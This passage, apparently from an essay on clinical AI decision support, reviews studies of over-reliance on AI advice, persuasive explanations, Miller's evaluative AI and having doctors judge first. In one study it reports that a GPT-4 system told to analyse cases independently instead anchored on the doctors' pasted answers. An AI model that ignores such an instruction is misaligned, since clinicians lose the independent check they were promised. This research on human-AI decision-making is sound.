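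Outcome data are also needed, but simple comparisons of outcomes mislead. In Shanghai, patients whose team disagreed with Watson's recommendations survived for a shorter time than the others. Disagreement was more common in older patients and complicated cases, so this does not show that the team should have followed Watson's recommendations. Imagine that 40 of 100 very sick patients would die if their doctors followed a system, but the doctors override it and only 30 die. Among 100 healthier patients, the doctors follow the system and 10 die. Patients whose doctors overrode the system die three times as often, even though the overrides saved ten lives.

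Random assignment avoids this problem. A hospital could show the explanation with a random half of the model's recommendations and have independent experts judge later which recommendations were sound. If doctors who saw the explanation rejected fewer sound recommendations and just as many unsound ones, some of the earlier overrides happened because the recommendations weren't explained well enough. If nothing changed, the doctors might lack authority or have other goals, or the explanation might be poor. The hospital would have to try a different explanation before ruling out that last possibility. For sepsis, where experts disagree about which recommendations are sound, the hospital would have to compare outcomes between patients whose doctors saw the explanation and patients whose doctors didn't. That could show whether the explanation helped on average, but not whether a particular doctor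 was right to wait two hours before starting the vasopressor.

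## Explanations that help people weigh options instead of deferring

An explanation can get people to follow more recommendations without making them any better at telling the sound ones from the unsound.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people use an AI system to help them judge whether moles are cancerous. Without an explanation, they follow 70 per cent of the system's right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90 per cent. An explanation that exposes mistakes leads them to follow 80 per cent of the right answers but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

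| | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80 times | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 74 | 50 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 78 | 75 |

The persuasive explanation helps in the first column only because the system is good, and it doesn't help when the system is no better than a coin toss.

### What earlier experiments found

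*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Some later papers give 370 as the number of studies.

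| People with AI, compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the people | 0.46 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people managed 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

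Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference. This is limited evidence against explanations, because the analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. It also grouped persuasive explanations with ones that expose mistakes. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so the analysis offers little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

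### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments that measured the effects of explanations separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final article in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

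| Change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as persuasive explanations would. People's response to poor explanations supports this reading. When the AI was right, people relied more on written explanations that dermatologists had rated low in quality than on equally poor heat maps or similar images.

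The written explanations still give the highest average accuracy. If the changes in the table held for a less accurate AI, written explanations would beat the bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Below about 61 per cent, people would do better with no AI. So whenever the AI's help was worth having, written explanations, the most persuasive version, would give the highest average accuracy. But that average treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, which a patient would not. It also hides how much less able people become to reach the right answer when the AI is wrong.

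In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. This task was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. AI predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's mistakes, but an accuracy of 11.5 per cent has little room to fall. Better evidence of resistance is that 320 medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

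Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the prediction. In the preprint, written explanations raised their accuracy by about 8 points less than the prediction alone did, but chance could explain the difference. The written explanations also brought doctors' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows she is probably wrong can send the patient to a dermatologist, a benefit that a score for correct diagnoses would not measure.

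The same text can mislead a patient but not a doctor. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This fits the earlier point that a list of important features could help a radiologist but not her patient.

### Three formats for radiologists

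The format of a written explanation may matter as much as whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

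| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| How often GPT-4's main diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step format worked best because it let radiologists check the reasoning and catch mistakes. The last row only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed far fewer incorrect diagnoses than those who saw the list, but no fewer than those who saw hardly any explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound.

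Some of the advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. This restriction also removed many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference.

The list's poor result may not count against AI that presents several options, because this list still made a recommendation. In the published example, about a woman with a mass behind her eye, GPT-4 labeled the first diagnosis the "best fit" and then mostly explained why the other four were less likely. It missed the correct diagnosis, a melanoma that had started in the eye. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that doctors see a list of five as complete and stop looking for a sixth. A design that helps people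 weigh options would have to give reasons in favor of the unlikely ones too, and leave room for options the system has not listed.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand how reliable the system is and those that get people to consider the evidence themselves. The simplest remedy of the second kind is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer and then let them revise, as researchers do when they measure reliance. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

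In the skin experiments, half of the participants decided before they saw the AI's answer. The other half saw it at once, decided, and then reconsidered with the answer hidden. The two groups' final accuracy was almost the same, but people seemed to defer more when they saw the AI's answer first. Among lay people, the share who were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right, was 8.4 points higher in that group, which could be chance. Among doctors who read written explanations, it was 19 points higher. This measure is rough because it also counts people who ignored the AI but didn't know the answers.

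A randomised trial found a small advantage for the opposite order. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs and criticised both.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's assessment | 82% |
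| Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But participants who saw the AI's assessment first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on.

One reason may be that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it evidently did not. In 48 per cent of the sampled cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had gone first, its lists included all three of another doctor's diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's input can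 push an AI toward either kind of recommendation. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the system finish its analysis before anyone shows it the doctor's answer.

Judging a case before seeing an AI's answer does not guarantee independence either. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormonal disorders and then revised their answers after seeing an AI's. Three other junior specialists had the AI's answers from the start. Both groups were right about half the time, but those who judged first were much more likely to be right and wrong on the same cases as the AI (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 in the other group).

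With so few doctors, individual habits could account for this. Or a doctor who has already done her own thinking may treat the second round as a chance to correct it, and the AI's answer is the only new information on the screen. All of these doctors worked from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials do the same. In a real consultation, a doctor who judges first can also ask the patient another question before looking at the AI's answer.

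### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that having people judge first does not go far enough, because the explanation the system then gives still supports only its own answer. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and rarely offers an opinion. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

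He calls a system that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". It would support a decision in these steps:

1. The system marks the options that are worth considering, without choosing among them.
2. The person picks one to examine, usually the one they already suspect.
3. The system shows the evidence for it and the evidence against it.
4. The person examines other options in the same way, or compares two of them.
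5. The person decides.

Miller bases this on studies of how experts think. In one, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it did best. Systems that recommend and explain tend to leave out evidence against their recommendations. The intensive care doctors who accepted one half of a sepsis recommendation and rejected the other would have found that evidence more useful.

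### One skin lesion, two designs

A simplified version of Miller's skin lesion example, with invented numbers, shows how the two designs differ. A man has a patch on his back that sometimes bleeds and has recently changed colour. His doctor thinks it is either a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. Before taking the bleeding and colour change into account, the doctor considers the two equally likely.

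Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis with a formula from statistics:

weight of evidence = log ( probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false )

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the findings are independent of each other, their weights can be added.

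| Finding | In basal cell carcinoma | In melanoma | Ratio | Weight for basal cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes bleeds | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Recent change of colour | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The total is −0.29, which corresponds to odds of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to 1, or a 43 per cent chance of basal cell carcinoma and a 57 per cent chance of melanoma.

A recommend-and-explain system would show the doctor "melanoma, 57 per cent" and give the change of colour as the reason. If she doubts this, she can reject it, but she gets no help assessing the alternative. An evaluative system would mark both melanoma and basal cell carcinoma as possible. She suspects basal cell carcinoma, so she looks at that first and sees that the bleeding supports it and the change of colour counts against it.

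She asks the patient about the colour, and he says he has been dabbing the patch with iodine, which stains skin brown. The change of colour is therefore no longer evidence, and without it the odds of basal cell carcinoma are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Le and colleagues let the person account for such knowledge by multiplying each weight by a number for its importance, which would be zero for the colour change.

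The doctor could have asked about the colour with either design. With the first, the answer would have taken away the only reason for the recommendation. With the second, she still has the bleeding as evidence and knows which diagnosis it supports. But she would send a sample to the laboratory whether the chance of melanoma was 57 per cent or 25 per cent. The evaluative design has improved her estimate but not changed her next step, so a value-of-information calculation would assign it no value in this case.

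*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes an existing tool that accepts a photograph of a skin lesion and shows the evidence for and against several diagnoses.

### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues tested the evaluative design on 302 lay people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third, evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

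| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score, called the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the actual outcome, so it penalises confident wrong answers. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, some noticed that two price bands had equally good evidence, so they realised how uncertain the answer was.

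The AI still influenced people without making a recommendation, though, because showing one-sided evidence has much the same effect as recommending an answer. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone in the follow-up's evaluative group chose it, although the house belonged in the high band.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The evaluative group could press one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against.

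| | Error score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average error, not far from the 0.25 a person would get by answering "50 per cent" every time, though the differences between groups could be chance. It was also significantly slower than the groups with no AI or only a recommendation. About 63 per cent of the group opened both kinds of evidence for all four individuals. When describing how they had decided, people in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for those without AI. The design was supposed to make people think harder about each case, but they seem to have left some of the thinking to the AI.

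The AI's accuracy may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In the house experiment, hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and agreement with right ones by about 7. Even on the assumption, generous to hiding, that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price band, showing the recommendation would produce more correct answers once the AI was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. Le and colleagues' AI was right half of the time, so hiding its recommendation could help a lot. Kornowicz's was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, close to the point where hiding would stop helping.

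Both studies tested lay people with little at stake, but Miller meant the design for experts who make important decisions and have time to explore them. So neither result settles whether the design would help a doctor.

### Showing only some of the reasons

Another approach, selective explanation, keeps the recommendation but presents only the reasons that a particular user is likely to find relevant, instead of everything that influenced the model. A doctor who already knows that the patch bleeds might see only that it has changed colour. The hope is that people will examine a few reasons more carefully than a long list.

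It matters who or what selects the reasons to show, because a system that leaves out whatever the doctor considers irrelevant may leave out the one reason that would have changed her mind. Xu and colleagues suggest a safer rule for clinicians, in which the system gives a brief reason when the doctor and the AI agree and more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when they disagree. This works only if the doctor gives her own diagnosis first, because the system needs it for comparison.

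A system can also withhold its recommendation in some cases. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which participants always saw the explanation, but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. Participants thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less. This is a sensible compromise when someone can estimate how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, which requires a record of how both have done on similar cases.

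### Time and lost accuracy

All these designs require more work from people, and they can lead people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In the first example in this section, people who saw the explanation that exposed mistakes made 78 correct decisions out of 100 with the better AI. They would have made 80 by always following the AI.

In real experiments, people with AI help also did worse than the AI alone. Lay people in the skin experiment were right 75.8 per cent of the time with the AI's help, while the AI was right 83.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right kidney diagnosis in their top three 37.2 per cent of the time on their own and 57.5 per cent with AI, compared with 77.1 per cent for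 GPT-5 alone. AI advice rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one in that trial, so most of the gap between assisted clinicians and GPT-5 came from good advice that clinicians did not take.

Theory also supports this conclusion. The ideal decision-maker in Proposition 1 would never do better without seeing a prediction, so withholding one can help only people who would misuse it. As AI systems improve, people are right to disagree with them in fewer cases, so there is less benefit in helping people disagree well.

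This objection seems right for factual questions that the AI answers much more accurately than the user. A lay person who wants to know whether a mole is a melanoma probably does better to accept a very accurate system's answer, and see a doctor, than to weigh evidence about borders and colours. Miller partly agrees. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable, and thinks recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers.

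The objection has much less force when the choice turns on values. Suppose the laboratory confirms that the man's patch is a basal cell carcinoma. Surgery would clear it in 95 of 100 such patients but leave a scar. A cream would clear it in 80 and leave no scar, after six weeks of sore skin. (These numbers are also invented.) If a cleared lesion is worth 1 to him and an uncleared one 0, and the scar would cost him *s* more than the weeks of soreness, then:

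expected value of surgery = 0.95 − *s*

expected value of the cream = 0.80

He should choose surgery if *s* is less than 0.15 and the cream if it is more. A better AI could replace the 95 and the 80 with more accurate figures for a patch of this size on a man of his age, but it could not find *s* in any number of medical records. Like Hal and Sal, two patients with the same prognosis can both be right to choose differently.

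The best design for such a choice therefore shows the man the AI's forecasts and lets him weigh the options himself. Hiding the forecasts would only make him worse informed, since neither he nor his doctor can improve on them by looking at the evidence.

Miller says his version of evaluative AI helps people identify options, judge what is likely to happen and make trade-offs, but does not help them determine what the people affected value, so someone still has to ask the man how much the scar matters to him. A list of pros and cons can also favour one option without recommending it. If the system lists the scar, the stitches and the time off work under surgery, but only "sore skin" under the cream, it favours the cream. The doctor can correct for this by asking the man which item on the list would change his mind.

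Some patients will read both columns and still ask what the system would recommend. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful. The system could instead give the man a conditional justification, like the one suggested for Alice, based on how much he would have to mind the scar for the cream to be the better choice.
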